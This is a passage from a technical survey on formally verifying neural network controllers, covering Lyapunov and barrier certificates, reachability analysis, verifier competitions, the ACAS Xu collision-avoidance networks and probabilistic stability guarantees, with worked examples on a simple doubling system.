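The training algorithm can use an approximate W to estimate where the edge of the region is. It can then draw half its samples from inside the estimated region and half from states where W is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely land inside the region, since the one finally found for the cart and pole filled less than 1% of the training box. The method simulates only a very short stretch of each trajectory and uses the network's estimate for the rest, as the Bellman equation does for a value function. It enlarges the training box until the box contains the trajectories that converge, and only then searches for counterexamples.

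For the cart and pole, the region found this way had an average volume of 306, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier method, which succeeded in one run out of five. For the pendulum with the stronger motor, the average volumes were 2,947 and 488. The earlier methods work in discrete time, so the comparison isn't exact, but this is unlikely to explain the roughly 300-fold difference for the cart and pole.

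The evidence is weaker for higher-dimensional systems. All the two-dimensional systems and the cart-pole have formal proofs. For three six-dimensional systems, a strong gradient search found no counterexample, and for one of them, the planar quadrotor, the verifier proved that a smaller set is invariant. For a twelve-dimensional quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories converged, but longer searches still often found states where the Lyapunov condition failed.

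An experiment that removed parts of the method suggests that a policy can work well even when its candidate V is invalid. With only the first stage, all sampled trajectories of the cart and pole converged in every run, but the gradient search also found counterexamples to V in every run. Without the first stage, the counterexample loop never produced a working policy for this system.

Other work uses Lipschitz bounds to make the networks easier to check. In the clipped doubling system, the drop in V at x = 0.5 is 0.25 and changes by at most 1 per unit of x, so this one evaluation proves that V falls at every state between 0.25 and 0.75. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) builds V and the policy from layers with a fixed Lipschitz bound and also derives limits on the second and third derivatives. With these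 limits, a few terms of a Taylor expansion bound the Lyapunov condition on a box more tightly than a single bound on the slope can. dReal, by comparison, uses only the values of an expression and runs on ordinary processors.

Limiting the slope of V restricts the choice of V very little, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a small positive constant reduces its slope and leaves it a Lyapunov function. The same limit on a policy can rule out good policies, so Wei and colleagues suggest giving the policy a larger bound. They test the method on six simulated systems, from a pendulum to an industrial arm, and require V to decrease under every disturbance up to a known size. The state then ends up in a small set around the target, where it may keep moving.

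### Policies that were trained first

Most reinforcement learning policies come without a Lyapunov function, but many training algorithms do produce an estimate of the value function. With discounting, that function can rise along a trajectory even when the loop is stable. Long and colleagues use it as a starting point all the same. They add a correction network and replace the decrease at every step with a decrease on average over the next M steps:

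(σ_1·V(x_1) + σ_2·V(x_2) + … + σ_M·V(x_M))/M < V(x_0),

where the weights σ_i are not negative and average at least 1. If V were at least V(x_0) at all of the next M states, the left side could not be smaller than V(x_0). So V must be lower at one of those states, and the argument can start again from there. Repeating it gives a falling sequence of values with gaps of at most M steps, and for a policy without abrupt jumps this is enough for asymptotic stability.

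The relaxed condition allows V to increase on some steps. In the doubling system without limits, the policy u = -2.5x gives x_next = -0.5x. Let V be x² for positive x and 9x² for negative x. From x = 1, V rises from 1 to 2.25 and then falls to 0.06, so V is not a Lyapunov function. With M = 2 and weights 0.4 and 1.6, however, the weighted average of V over the next two steps is 0.5 from both x = 1, where V is 1, and x = -1, where V is 9. The two-step condition therefore holds everywhere away from zero. For the discounted optimal policies of the same system, using two steps lowers the certified threshold on the discount factor from 0.809 to 0.623, and using more steps brings it closer to the true value of 1/3.

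Long and colleagues then applied the condition to policies trained by three standard algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD-MPC) on two simulated tasks. In one, a weak motor swings a pendulum upright, and in the other, a cart swings up a pole. The correction and the weights σ_i came from networks with three layers of width 64, trained on simulated trajectories to satisfy the condition with a margin of 2%. Training took about 40 minutes for the pendulum, with M = 15, and about four hours for the cart and pole, with M = 20. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart and pole. The cart-and-pole test left out PPO, whose policy failed from some starting states.

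These results come from tests, not proofs. Training and testing also excluded a ball around the target, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole, because trained policies often settle near the target rather than exactly on it. The ball of radius 0.5 includes states in which the pole is motionless but leans by almost 29 degrees.

For the pendulum, the condition must fail somewhere if the policy is continuous, as the PPO and SAC networks are. The angles at which the pendulum could start at rest form a closed ring, and a continuous policy moves this ring without breaking it. After any number of steps, the ring still goes once around the full circle, so some starting angle leaves the pendulum pointing straight down at that moment. But if the condition held at every state outside the ball, every start would reach the ball within a fixed number of steps, and a policy that balances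 the pendulum would keep it near upright from then on. No starting angle could then leave it pointing straight down after that many steps, which is a contradiction. The region where the condition fails is presumably so small that 10,000 samples missed it. This hardly matters to someone using the pendulum, but it shows that a condition can hold at every sampled state and still fail at others.

Long and colleagues have formal proofs for small policies that they trained together with V. They used α,β-CROWN to check the multi-step condition for three systems. The table lists the volume of the certified region.

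| System | State dimensions | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle tracking a path | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The certified region more than doubled for the pendulum and grew by about 10% for the other two systems. The policies had only eight neurons per layer, with four layers for the two-dimensional systems and two for the quadrotor. V was quadratic for every system except the pendulum. Here the weights σ_i are constants chosen by grid search, because verifying a network that computes them is still too hard. Verification took longer with each added step, because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state.

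The two pendulum experiments differ in difficulty. In the formal proof, the motor's maximum torque is about eight times the most that gravity can exert on the pendulum, so the motor can lift it directly. In the sampled test, the motor has a fifth of the torque it would need to do that, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth. Long and colleagues note that earlier formal proofs for such weak motors covered only small neighbourhoods of the upright position, and their own formal proof does not cover weak motors.

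If V is allowed to rise, the set where V is below ρ still lies within the region of attraction, but it is no longer invariant, so a trajectory can leave it for a few steps before coming back. An engineer who wants to use the same set as a safety limit needs the one-step condition.

### Reaching a target without entering danger

Lyapunov-barrier certificates combine convergence and safety in one function. For a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a target set, they require some level b and some ε > 0 such that

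- V is at most b at every starting state,
- V is above b at every unsafe state,
- from every state outside the target with V at most b, V falls by at least ε in one step.

V then never rises above b before the state reaches the target, so the state cannot become unsafe on the way. V also has a lowest value, so it can fall by ε only a limited number of times, which limits how many steps the state can take to reach the target. In the clipped doubling system, suppose the starting states are |x| ≤ 0.9, the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 0.95 and the target is |x| ≤ 0.1. With V = |x|, the smallest drop outside the target is 0.05, so the state arrives within 0.8/0.05 = 16 steps. It actually takes at most five. Because the target has some width, this kind of certificate avoids the difficulty at the equilibrium, but it doesn't prove that the state stays in the target.

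In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) produced such certificates for a simulated spacecraft that a reinforcement learning policy steers to a docking target. Because a single network for the whole manoeuvre was difficult to train and verify, they used a chain of certificates, each guaranteeing that the spacecraft reaches the starting set of the next. They also made some of the conditions hold by construction, so that training could focus on the decrease condition. Together, the certificates guarantee that the spacecraft reaches the target and stays safe from the chosen starting states, provided it follows the docking model's equations of motion.

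### How well the verifiers perform

An annual competition compares neural network verifiers on shared problems and equally priced hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. Tools earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first overall, and Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

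One set of 80 Lyapunov stability problems uses a policy and a Lyapunov function V for a planar quadrotor with six state dimensions, together with a small ReLU network that approximates the quadrotor's dynamics, 275 parameters in all. For each problem, a tool must prove that the Lyapunov condition holds on a ring of states where V lies between two random levels, or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, under time limits that averaged less than half a minute. Two other tools produced no proofs, though NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight.

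This is much faster than the 2.4 days that Li and colleagues needed for a quadrotor of the same dimension, but the problems differ in most other respects. The competition uses discrete-time, piecewise-linear dynamics, and α,β-CROWN's own developers trained the networks with a method designed to make verification easier. The proofs hold for the network that approximates the quadrotor's dynamics, and extending them to the quadrotor's equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

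A second set contains twelve problems on safety certificates, in networks with roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state dimensions. The set includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning. Three tools settled all twelve problems, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six, which shows that a trained certificate can be plausible but wrong.

Verifiers have bugs too. In the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Users can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network, but they currently have to take a claimed proof on trust. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check.

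### Where the proofs stop

Close to the equilibrium, the drop in V goes to zero and every numerical bound eventually becomes too loose. With plain interval arithmetic, the clipped doubling system needs about ten more intervals on each side for every tenfold reduction of the gap around 0, and no finite number closes it. Verifiers therefore leave out a small region or allow a small error. The tutorial on α,β-CROWN, for example, checks that

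V(x_next) - V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 0.000001.

This proves that V falls wherever it is above 0.00001, but does not cover smaller values. With V = x², the state is guaranteed to come within about 0.003 of the target and stay there, but not to converge to it. Li and colleagues leave the set where V is below some level c out of their check, and prove that trajectories enter this set in finite time and never leave it, which is enough for most machines.

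A separate argument can sometimes cover the region left out around the target. In the doubling system, neither neuron switches on or off while |x| is below 0.01, so the loop there is exactly x_next = 0.5x and converges. For a smooth policy, an engineer can linearise the closed loop at the target and solve for a quadratic Lyapunov function, which is valid in some small neighbourhood. The proof is complete if that neighbourhood covers the region left out. *Hyperlyve* also aims for a proof that includes the origin.

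Rounding causes a related problem because the theorems concern real numbers, whereas policies and most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 1 carry an error of up to about 10⁻⁷. If a network computes V = x² as a difference of two such numbers, then under the halving policy the true drop of 0.75x² is smaller than the error for all states within about 0.0004 of the target. The 2026 competition had to change its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a condition by no more than a set tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. The new rules accept a counterexample only if it satisfies the original conditions exactly when a fixed reference program runs the network. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on that program.

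Dimension is the most serious practical limit. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions, a trillion in six and 10²⁴ in twelve. Branch and bound avoids most of this work by discarding large boxes early, but running times for the pendulum, the cart and pole, and the quadrotor still rise from seconds to days. The networks are also small, with layers of eight neurons in Long and colleagues' formal proofs, compared with defaults of 64 to 256 in standard training libraries. Long and colleagues have not yet applied the method to humanoid robots or dexterous hands.

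Faster computers would not remove the last limit. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) proved, in *The Stability of Saturated Linear Dynamical Systems Is Undecidable*, that no algorithm can decide for every matrix A whether the system

x_next = clip(Ax)

is globally asymptotically stable, where clip limits each component to the range from -1 to 1. The theorem applies directly to neural policies. If the action sets the next state, x_next = u, then a ReLU network with two hidden neurons per component computes u = clip(Ax) exactly, by the same formula as in the doubling system. Even with the simplest possible dynamics, then, no program can take an arbitrary ReLU policy and always answer correctly whether the loop is stable.

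The theorem still allows proofs for particular policies. If the dynamics, the policy and V are all piecewise linear and the region is bounded, mixed-integer programming can in principle always determine whether V decreases by a given margin. However, no algorithm can determine in general whether a suitable V exists.

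## Computing every state the system can reach

Some safety questions concern only a limited time. An engineer may need to know whether a car keeps its distance during the five seconds after the car ahead brakes, and a Lyapunov function would prove more than that. Reachability analysis answers such questions by following all the starting states at once:

1. Describe the starting states by a set X_0.
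2. Compute a set that contains every action the policy can take from X_0.
3. Push the states and actions through the dynamics model, together with any disturbances, to get a set X_1 that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether X_1 touches a forbidden state. If it does not, repeat from X_1.

Computing the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Tools therefore compute enclosures, which are sets that contain the exact set and may be larger. If X_k contains every state the loop can be in after k steps, X_(k+1) contains every state it can be in after k + 1, so the enclosures cover all trajectories, including those that nobody simulated. If no enclosure contains a forbidden state, the loop is safe. If one does, either the loop is unsafe or the enclosure is too large and the alarm is false.

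### Intervals, zonotopes and Taylor models

An interval gives a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Intervals take little computation, but they lose every relation between variables. Suppose the doubling system x_next = 2x + u starts between 0.9 and 1.1 under the halving policy u = -1.5x. The true next set is [0.45, 0.55]. Interval arithmetic bounds 2x by [1.8, 2.2] and u by [-1.65, -1.35], and adds the two to get [0.15, 0.85]. The lower bound combines the value of 2x at x = 0.9 with an action that the policy takes only at x = 1.1.

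The width grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in the first step, and by the same factor of 3.5 at every later step. After two steps the enclosure is [-0.975, 1.475], while the true set is [0.225, 0.275]. With a limit of |x| ≤ 1.2, the analysis would raise a false alarm. After ten steps the enclosure is about 55,000 wide, although the loop is stable and the true set is only 0.0002 wide.

Cutting the set into n equal pieces at each step and merging the results afterwards multiplies the enclosure's width by 0.5 + 3/n, so seven pieces are enough to make it shrink. But seven pieces along each axis of a twelve-dimensional system make almost 14 billion boxes.

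A zonotope keeps linear relations between variables. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the standard definition,

Z = { c + Gβ : every entry of β lies between -1 and 1 },

where c is the centre and the columns of the matrix G are the generators. In the plane, this is a polygon that is symmetric about its centre. A linear map x → Wx + b turns c into Wc + b and G into WG, with no error. The starting set above is x = 1 + 0.1β, so the action is u = -1.5 - 0.15β with the same β, and

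x_next = 2(1 + 0.1β) - 1.5 - 0.15β = 0.5 + 0.05β.

This is exactly [0.45, 0.55]. The enclosure stays exact at all later steps too, because everything in this loop is linear.

Zonotopes lose precision where a function bends. Take the version of the policy that clips the action to between -1 and 1, and start from x = 0.7 + 0.1β₁. The policy reaches its limit at x = 2/3, inside this set. A zonotope method encloses the bend between two parallel lines and adds a new, independent variable β₂ for the gap between them. The result is

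x_next = 0.417 + 0.15β₁ + 0.033β₂,

or [0.233, 0.6]. The true set is [0.3, 0.6], and interval arithmetic gives [0.2, 0.7]. Every neuron that might be either active or inactive adds a generator in this way. To keep the computation manageable, tools merge small generators from time to time, which enlarges the set. Bound propagation preserves the link between state and action in a similar way.

A Taylor model can also represent curvature. It consists of a polynomial in the starting state and an interval that bounds whatever the polynomial leaves out. If x = 1 + 0.1β, then x² = 1 + 0.2β + 0.01β². A second-order Taylor model keeps all three terms, whereas a zonotope must replace the last one with a new variable that ranges from 0 to 0.01. The polynomial can also include time, so that it covers the moments between the policy's decisions. A Taylor model loses the detail inside the leftover interval,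 and that interval can grow from step to step, just as in plain interval arithmetic. A higher-order polynomial makes the interval smaller but has many more terms.

### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for systems with neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted twelve tasks. In eleven of the tasks, the physical system moves in continuous time, and the policy reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action in between. The twelfth, an aircraft-avoidance task, runs in one-second steps. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a variant that can represent curved sets. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the dynamics. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses bound propagation and JuliaReach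 uses zonotopes. The table shows the proof times in seconds for these three tools in nine cases.

| Task | State variables | Time covered (decisions) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first policy | 4 | 1 s (20) | No proof | 67 | 825 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s (30) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
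| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 412 | 135 | No proof |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | 33 | 3,466 | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | No proof | Not reported | No proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | 227, smaller start | No proof | Not reported |

For ten of the twelve tasks, at least one tool settled every case with a proof or a counterexample, although the tools simplified how the pilot responds in the aircraft-avoidance task. Some policies failed. For example, three tools showed that the policy for a twelve-dimensional airplane model lets the airplane leave its safe range within two seconds.

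The number of state variables is a poor predictor of difficulty. CORA verified the quadrotor in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to a hundredth of its size. The cart and pole has just four state variables, but its policy makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and each one can enlarge the enclosure. CORA's proof for it covers starting ranges 40% as wide as the task specifies. Nobody solved the full docking task. Its speed limit rises linearly with the distance to the target, but the condition is nonlinear in the state variables because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. CORA's enclosure grew extremely large even though simulated trajectories looked stable.

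The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the policy updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, the single-pendulum policy fails because one trajectory reaches the required range too late. The other three tools proved the policy correct with an update every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be right because changing when the policy updates changes the closed-loop system.

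The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become faster. None of the networks in these problems has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Proofs that cover a few seconds of a system's behavior are therefore routine for small networks, as long as the system's equations are well known and the set of starting states is small.

### Training on whole sets

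The two navigation policies in the table have the same size and task, but CORA verified one about 180 times faster than the other. The one verified faster was trained with set-based reinforcement learning, which Wendl, Koller and colleagues describe in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This method does part of the reachability calculation during training to prepare the policy for verification.

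Suppose each sensor reading can be off by up to ε. The algorithm replaces the measured state s with a zonotope that has centre s and generators of length ε, and passes it through the policy to get a zonotope of actions. The system receives the action at the centre. The training objective keeps its usual term, which moves the central action towards higher predicted reward, and adds a term that penalises the logarithm of the width of the action set. Each point in the set thus has its own gradient, which pulls it towards the centre. A second variant also passes the sets through the network that predicts the reward and penalises the width of that network's output.

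Wendl and colleagues compared the trained policies by a guaranteed lower bound on total reward, which is the worst total reward over the computed reachable sets. On the navigation robot, a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves only vertically, they could verify the set-trained policies for sensor errors up to nine times larger than for policies with standard training. Adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging sensor error and trains on it, made policies more robust against the same kind of search but did not improve the guaranteed bound. Set-trained policies were also easier to verify with tools that do not use zonotopes. One such tool, NNV, verified the set-trained navigation policy in 32 minutes but could not verify the standard one.

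A policy with a small action set can still have a large reachable set. In the doubling system with u = -a(x + e), where e is a sensor error of at most ε, the action varies by up to aε at a given state, so the penalty favours a small a. But the long-run bound on |x| is 3ε for a = 1.5 and 11ε for a = 1.1, because the weaker policy corrects past errors more slowly. The reward has to keep the penalty from weakening the policy too much. It evidently did so in Wendl and colleagues' experiments, since the variant that penalises only the action set held up best under large errors. That variant was also more cautious, and its quadrotor reached the goal later.

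Penalising only the action set less than doubles the training time of standard methods, while the other variant takes three to five times as long as they do. Neither variant guarantees a robust policy, so an engineer still has to run a verifier after training. No available verifier could check the policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so the evidence of its robustness comes from simulated attacks.

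Training can also aim to prove safety over a longer horizon. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, start with a short horizon and extend it as training succeeds, reusing results from earlier verification runs. When one policy cannot cover all starting states, they train several and choose one based on the starting state. On five control problems, they verified safety over horizons up to ten times longer than earlier methods did. The proofs use a neural network to model the system's dynamics and do not account for that network's errors.

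### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, one of the most popular test cases for neural network verifiers, is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Engineers computed its policy by dynamic programming rather than trial and error, solving the Bellman equation for a model of encounters with random manoeuvres. The solution was a table of scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The seven state variables are the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

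The table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned it out, it was more than 2 GB, too large for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced it with neural networks about a thousandth of that size. Small errors in a network's scores can change the advisory, because the best two scores are often close. With an ordinary squared-error loss, a network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. A loss that penalised ranking errors more heavily raised this to 90–94%.

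A single large network was 50 times slower than the table, so Julian and colleagues used 45 small ones instead, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. In ten million simulated encounters, there were 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters with the final networks and 1.47 with the table.

Simulations cover only finitely many encounters, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex to prove properties of the networks for all inputs in a region. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to ReLU neurons. It lets neurons temporarily violate their equations while it searches for a solution, and treats a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. It could therefore analyse networks with 300 neurons each, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle.

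Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. In 42 networks, they proved that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead under the specified conditions. They also proved that one network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another property failed in one network, and the check found an input where the network's output differed from the table. A few checks ran out of time. The solver used floating-point arithmetic, so even the successful checks are valid only if rounding errors stayed small.

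Each of these properties concerns a single advisory at a single moment. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, called them "only sanity checks", because they do not show that the aircraft stay apart over time. They built two simpler systems modelled on the ACAS X family and followed the reachable sets through whole encounters. They proved both systems safe within limits on how the aircraft move, such as fixed speeds for both aircraft in the horizontal system.

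Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took on the original 45 networks over the full range of speeds. They made the task as easy as possible for the system, with perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory at once. Their method rounds the state to a grid before it reaches the network, so the network has only finitely many inputs and the analysis can simply run it on each of them. It then works backwards from the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation:

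1. Divide the near-collisions into 1,267,200 small sets.
2. For each set and each possible turn, compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Keep only the states from which the networks would have advised that turn.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

Within about a minute, the search traced a near-collision back to the start of an encounter. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters with the original networks and without rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a faster intruder approached from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its way, but the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. The average collision rate can hide such a case because it also reflects the collisions that the system prevents.

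Random simulation found few of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated encounters at equal altitude in batches of 1.5 million and found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch. Across 100 batches, none involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. When vertical separation also changed during the encounter, simulation found a near-collision only about once in 14 batches.

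A check of 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes, proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers only the version of the system with rounded inputs, and it checks separation only once per second. An engineer could make it apply to the real system by building the same rounding into the aircraft. Compression may not have caused the failures, because the original table might give the same advice.

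The earlier proofs could not rule out these failures because they covered only the network, not how the system responds or how successive actions combine. In the doubling system, for example, a sensible property to verify is that the action always pushes towards zero, meaning u is negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative. The policy u = -0.5x has this property at every state, so a verifier would pass it. But the closed loop is x_next = 1.5x, so the state grows without bound from any nonzero start.

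### From a finite horizon to unlimited time

A reachability proof for five seconds does not cover the sixth. It extends to unlimited time if the enclosures stop producing new states. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, compute enclosures X_0, X_1, X_2 and so on until, for some k,

X_k ⊆ X_0 ∪ X_1 ∪ … ∪ X_(k-1),

and none of these sets contains a forbidden state. From any state in the union, the next state is also in the union, so the union is an invariant set and the loop is safe forever.

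Starting from the interval [-1, 1], the halving policy meets this condition after one step if the sets are computed exactly. Plain interval arithmetic gives [-3.5, 3.5] as the next set, which proves nothing. Exact sets can also fail to meet the condition. From [0.9, 1.1], they move towards zero without ever overlapping. Enlarging the second set from [0.45, 0.55] to [0, 0.55] makes the condition hold, because the third set is then [0, 0.275], which lies inside the second.

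Bacci and colleagues computed the reachable states for a cruise-control task, where a trained policy follows a car moving at constant speed. When they enclosed the states in boxes, the boxes were so loose that they included a distance of zero between the cars, which was a false alarm. Octagons kept the distance positive, but they also included the cars' positions along the road, which increase forever, so every step produced a new set. A shape designed for the task bounded the distance but not the positions, and this gave an invariant set. The user has to supply such a shape for each system, and the procedure may never stop. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* instead uses zonotopes to train and verify a barrier function at the same time. Hamilton-Jacobi methods, which some safety filters use, compute the largest set of states in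 which some policy could keep the system safe.

Reachability analysis can also prove convergence when combined with a Lyapunov function that is valid only near the target. Under the clipped policy, x² is a Lyapunov function for |x| ≤ 2/3, where the state halves at every step. Starting states between 0.9 and 0.95 lie outside this region. They reach [0.8, 0.9] after one step and [0.6, 0.8] after two, and the zonotope calculation above encloses the third set in [0.233, 0.6]. That interval lies inside the region, so every trajectory from the starting set converges to zero. Interval arithmetic gives [0.2, 0.7] at the third step, which extends slightly past 2/3 and so does not complete the proof. One step later, its enclosure grows to [-0.6, 1.1].

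## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A reachable set has to account for every disturbance that can occur. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so after one step the set is the whole number line and excludes no state. Under such noise, a guarantee has to leave out some unlikely outcomes and bound their probability.

With noise added, the doubling system becomes x_next = 2x + u + w, where w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and independent from step to step. Under the halving policy with no limit on u, the closed loop is x_next = 0.5x + w. The influence of the starting state fades, but every step adds noise, so x keeps fluctuating around 0 instead of converging to it, and its variance settles at σ²/(1 - 0.25) ≈ 1.33σ².

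### Stability in expectation

Mean-square stability requires the average of |x_k|² over all possible runs to go to zero. Almost-sure stability requires the state to converge to its target with probability one. A system can be almost-surely stable without being mean-square stable. Suppose the factor in the doubling system is 1.2 or 2.8 with equal probability at each step, there is no other noise, and the policy is u = -x. Each step then multiplies the state by 0.2 or 1.8. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.36, and both kinds are equally frequent in the long run, so the state converges to zero with probability one. But the average of x² grows by 64% per step, because a few runs with many factors of 1.8 make up most of it.

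Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, certify almost-sure stability with a function V that is never negative and satisfies

E[V(x_next)] ≤ V(x) - ε

at every state outside a target set, for some fixed ε > 0. This is the expected-decrease condition. V may rise on an unlucky step as long as it falls on average. A random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale, which gives these certificates their name.

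V falls by at least ε on average at each step outside the target and cannot go below zero, so the expected time to reach the target is at most V(x_0)/ε. The proof also assumes a bounded state space, Lipschitz dynamics and policy, and a target set that the state cannot leave under any possible noise value. Gaussian noise violates the last assumption for every bounded target.

Bounded noise satisfies this condition. If w has mean 0 and never exceeds 0.1 in size, and the halving policy is clipped to |u| ≤ 1, then |x| stays at or below 0.2 once it gets there, since 0.5·0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. For |x| between 0.2 and 0.9, V = |x| falls by at least 0.1 per step on average, so from 0.9 the state reaches the target within nine steps on average. A worst-case analysis could not prove that the state reaches the target, because it must allow for noise of +0.1 at every step, which has probability zero but would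 hold the state at 0.9 forever.

The expected time also limits how likely long delays are. The probability of needing t steps or more is at most 9/t, which is 1.8% for t = 500. Lechner and colleagues give a second bound for systems whose state moves a limited distance per step, which is about 0.02% here.

### Limited actions and Gaussian noise

With Gaussian noise and |u| ≤ 1, every policy for the doubling system eventually loses control. Consider a state above 1 and write d = x - 1. Since u is at least -1, d_next is at least 2d + w, and after k steps

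d_k ≥ 2^k·(d_0 + w_0/2 + w_1/4 + … + w_(k-1)/2^k).

The noise terms are as likely to add up to a positive number as to a negative one. With d_0 > 0, the bracket therefore has a positive limit with probability above one half, and the state then grows without bound. The same holds below -1. Let q be the probability that |w| exceeds 1. From inside the interval, the noise moves the state outside it with probability at least q, whatever the action. So from every state, the chance of escaping for good is at least q/2. This bound continues to apply until the run escapes, so the run eventually escapes with probability one.

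The wait can be very long, since q is about 10⁻²³ when σ = 0.1. A useful guarantee can still cover a finite time or the period until the state reaches a target.

Finite-time bounds rest on Ville's inequality: the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at M_0 ever reaches a level λ is at most M_0/λ. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 euro in a game that never favours the player has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 euros.

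Take σ = 0.1, the clipped halving policy and V = exp(9x²) - 1. While |x| stays below 0.9, V rises by at most 0.104 per step on average. If N steps are planned, V plus 0.104 for each step still to come is a supermartingale. V is 0 at the start x = 0 and about 1,465 at |x| = 0.9, so

P(|x| reaches 0.9 within N steps) ≤ 0.104·N/1465.

This is 0.7% for 100 steps, and the bound becomes useless after about 14,000 steps. The bound depends heavily on the choice of V. With V = x², the same argument gives 0.01·N/0.81, which is useless after 81 steps. Both bounds are loose. To reach 0.9, the state must first leave the range |x| ≤ 2/3, where the loop is linear, and a direct calculation shows that the chance of leaving it within 100 steps is below one in a million.

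### Reaching a target before a bad set

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, combine the two arguments. To prove that the state reaches a target before an unsafe set with probability at least p, they require a nonnegative V such that

- V is at most 1 at every starting state,
- V is at least 1/(1 - p) at every unsafe state,
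- V falls by at least ε on average from every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 - p).

By Ville's inequality, the probability that V rises from 1 to 1/(1 - p) is at most 1 - p. The fixed decrease ε prevents a run from staying between the two sets forever, so every run in which V stays below 1/(1 - p) reaches the target.

For the doubling system with Gaussian noise, V = exp(9x² - 2.25) meets these conditions when the starting states are |x| ≤ 0.5, the target is |x| ≤ 0.2 and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 0.9. V is at most 1 on the starting states and at least 154 on the unsafe states, so the state reaches the target before any unsafe state with probability at least 99.3%. The guarantee needs no time limit because it covers only the time until the state reaches the target.

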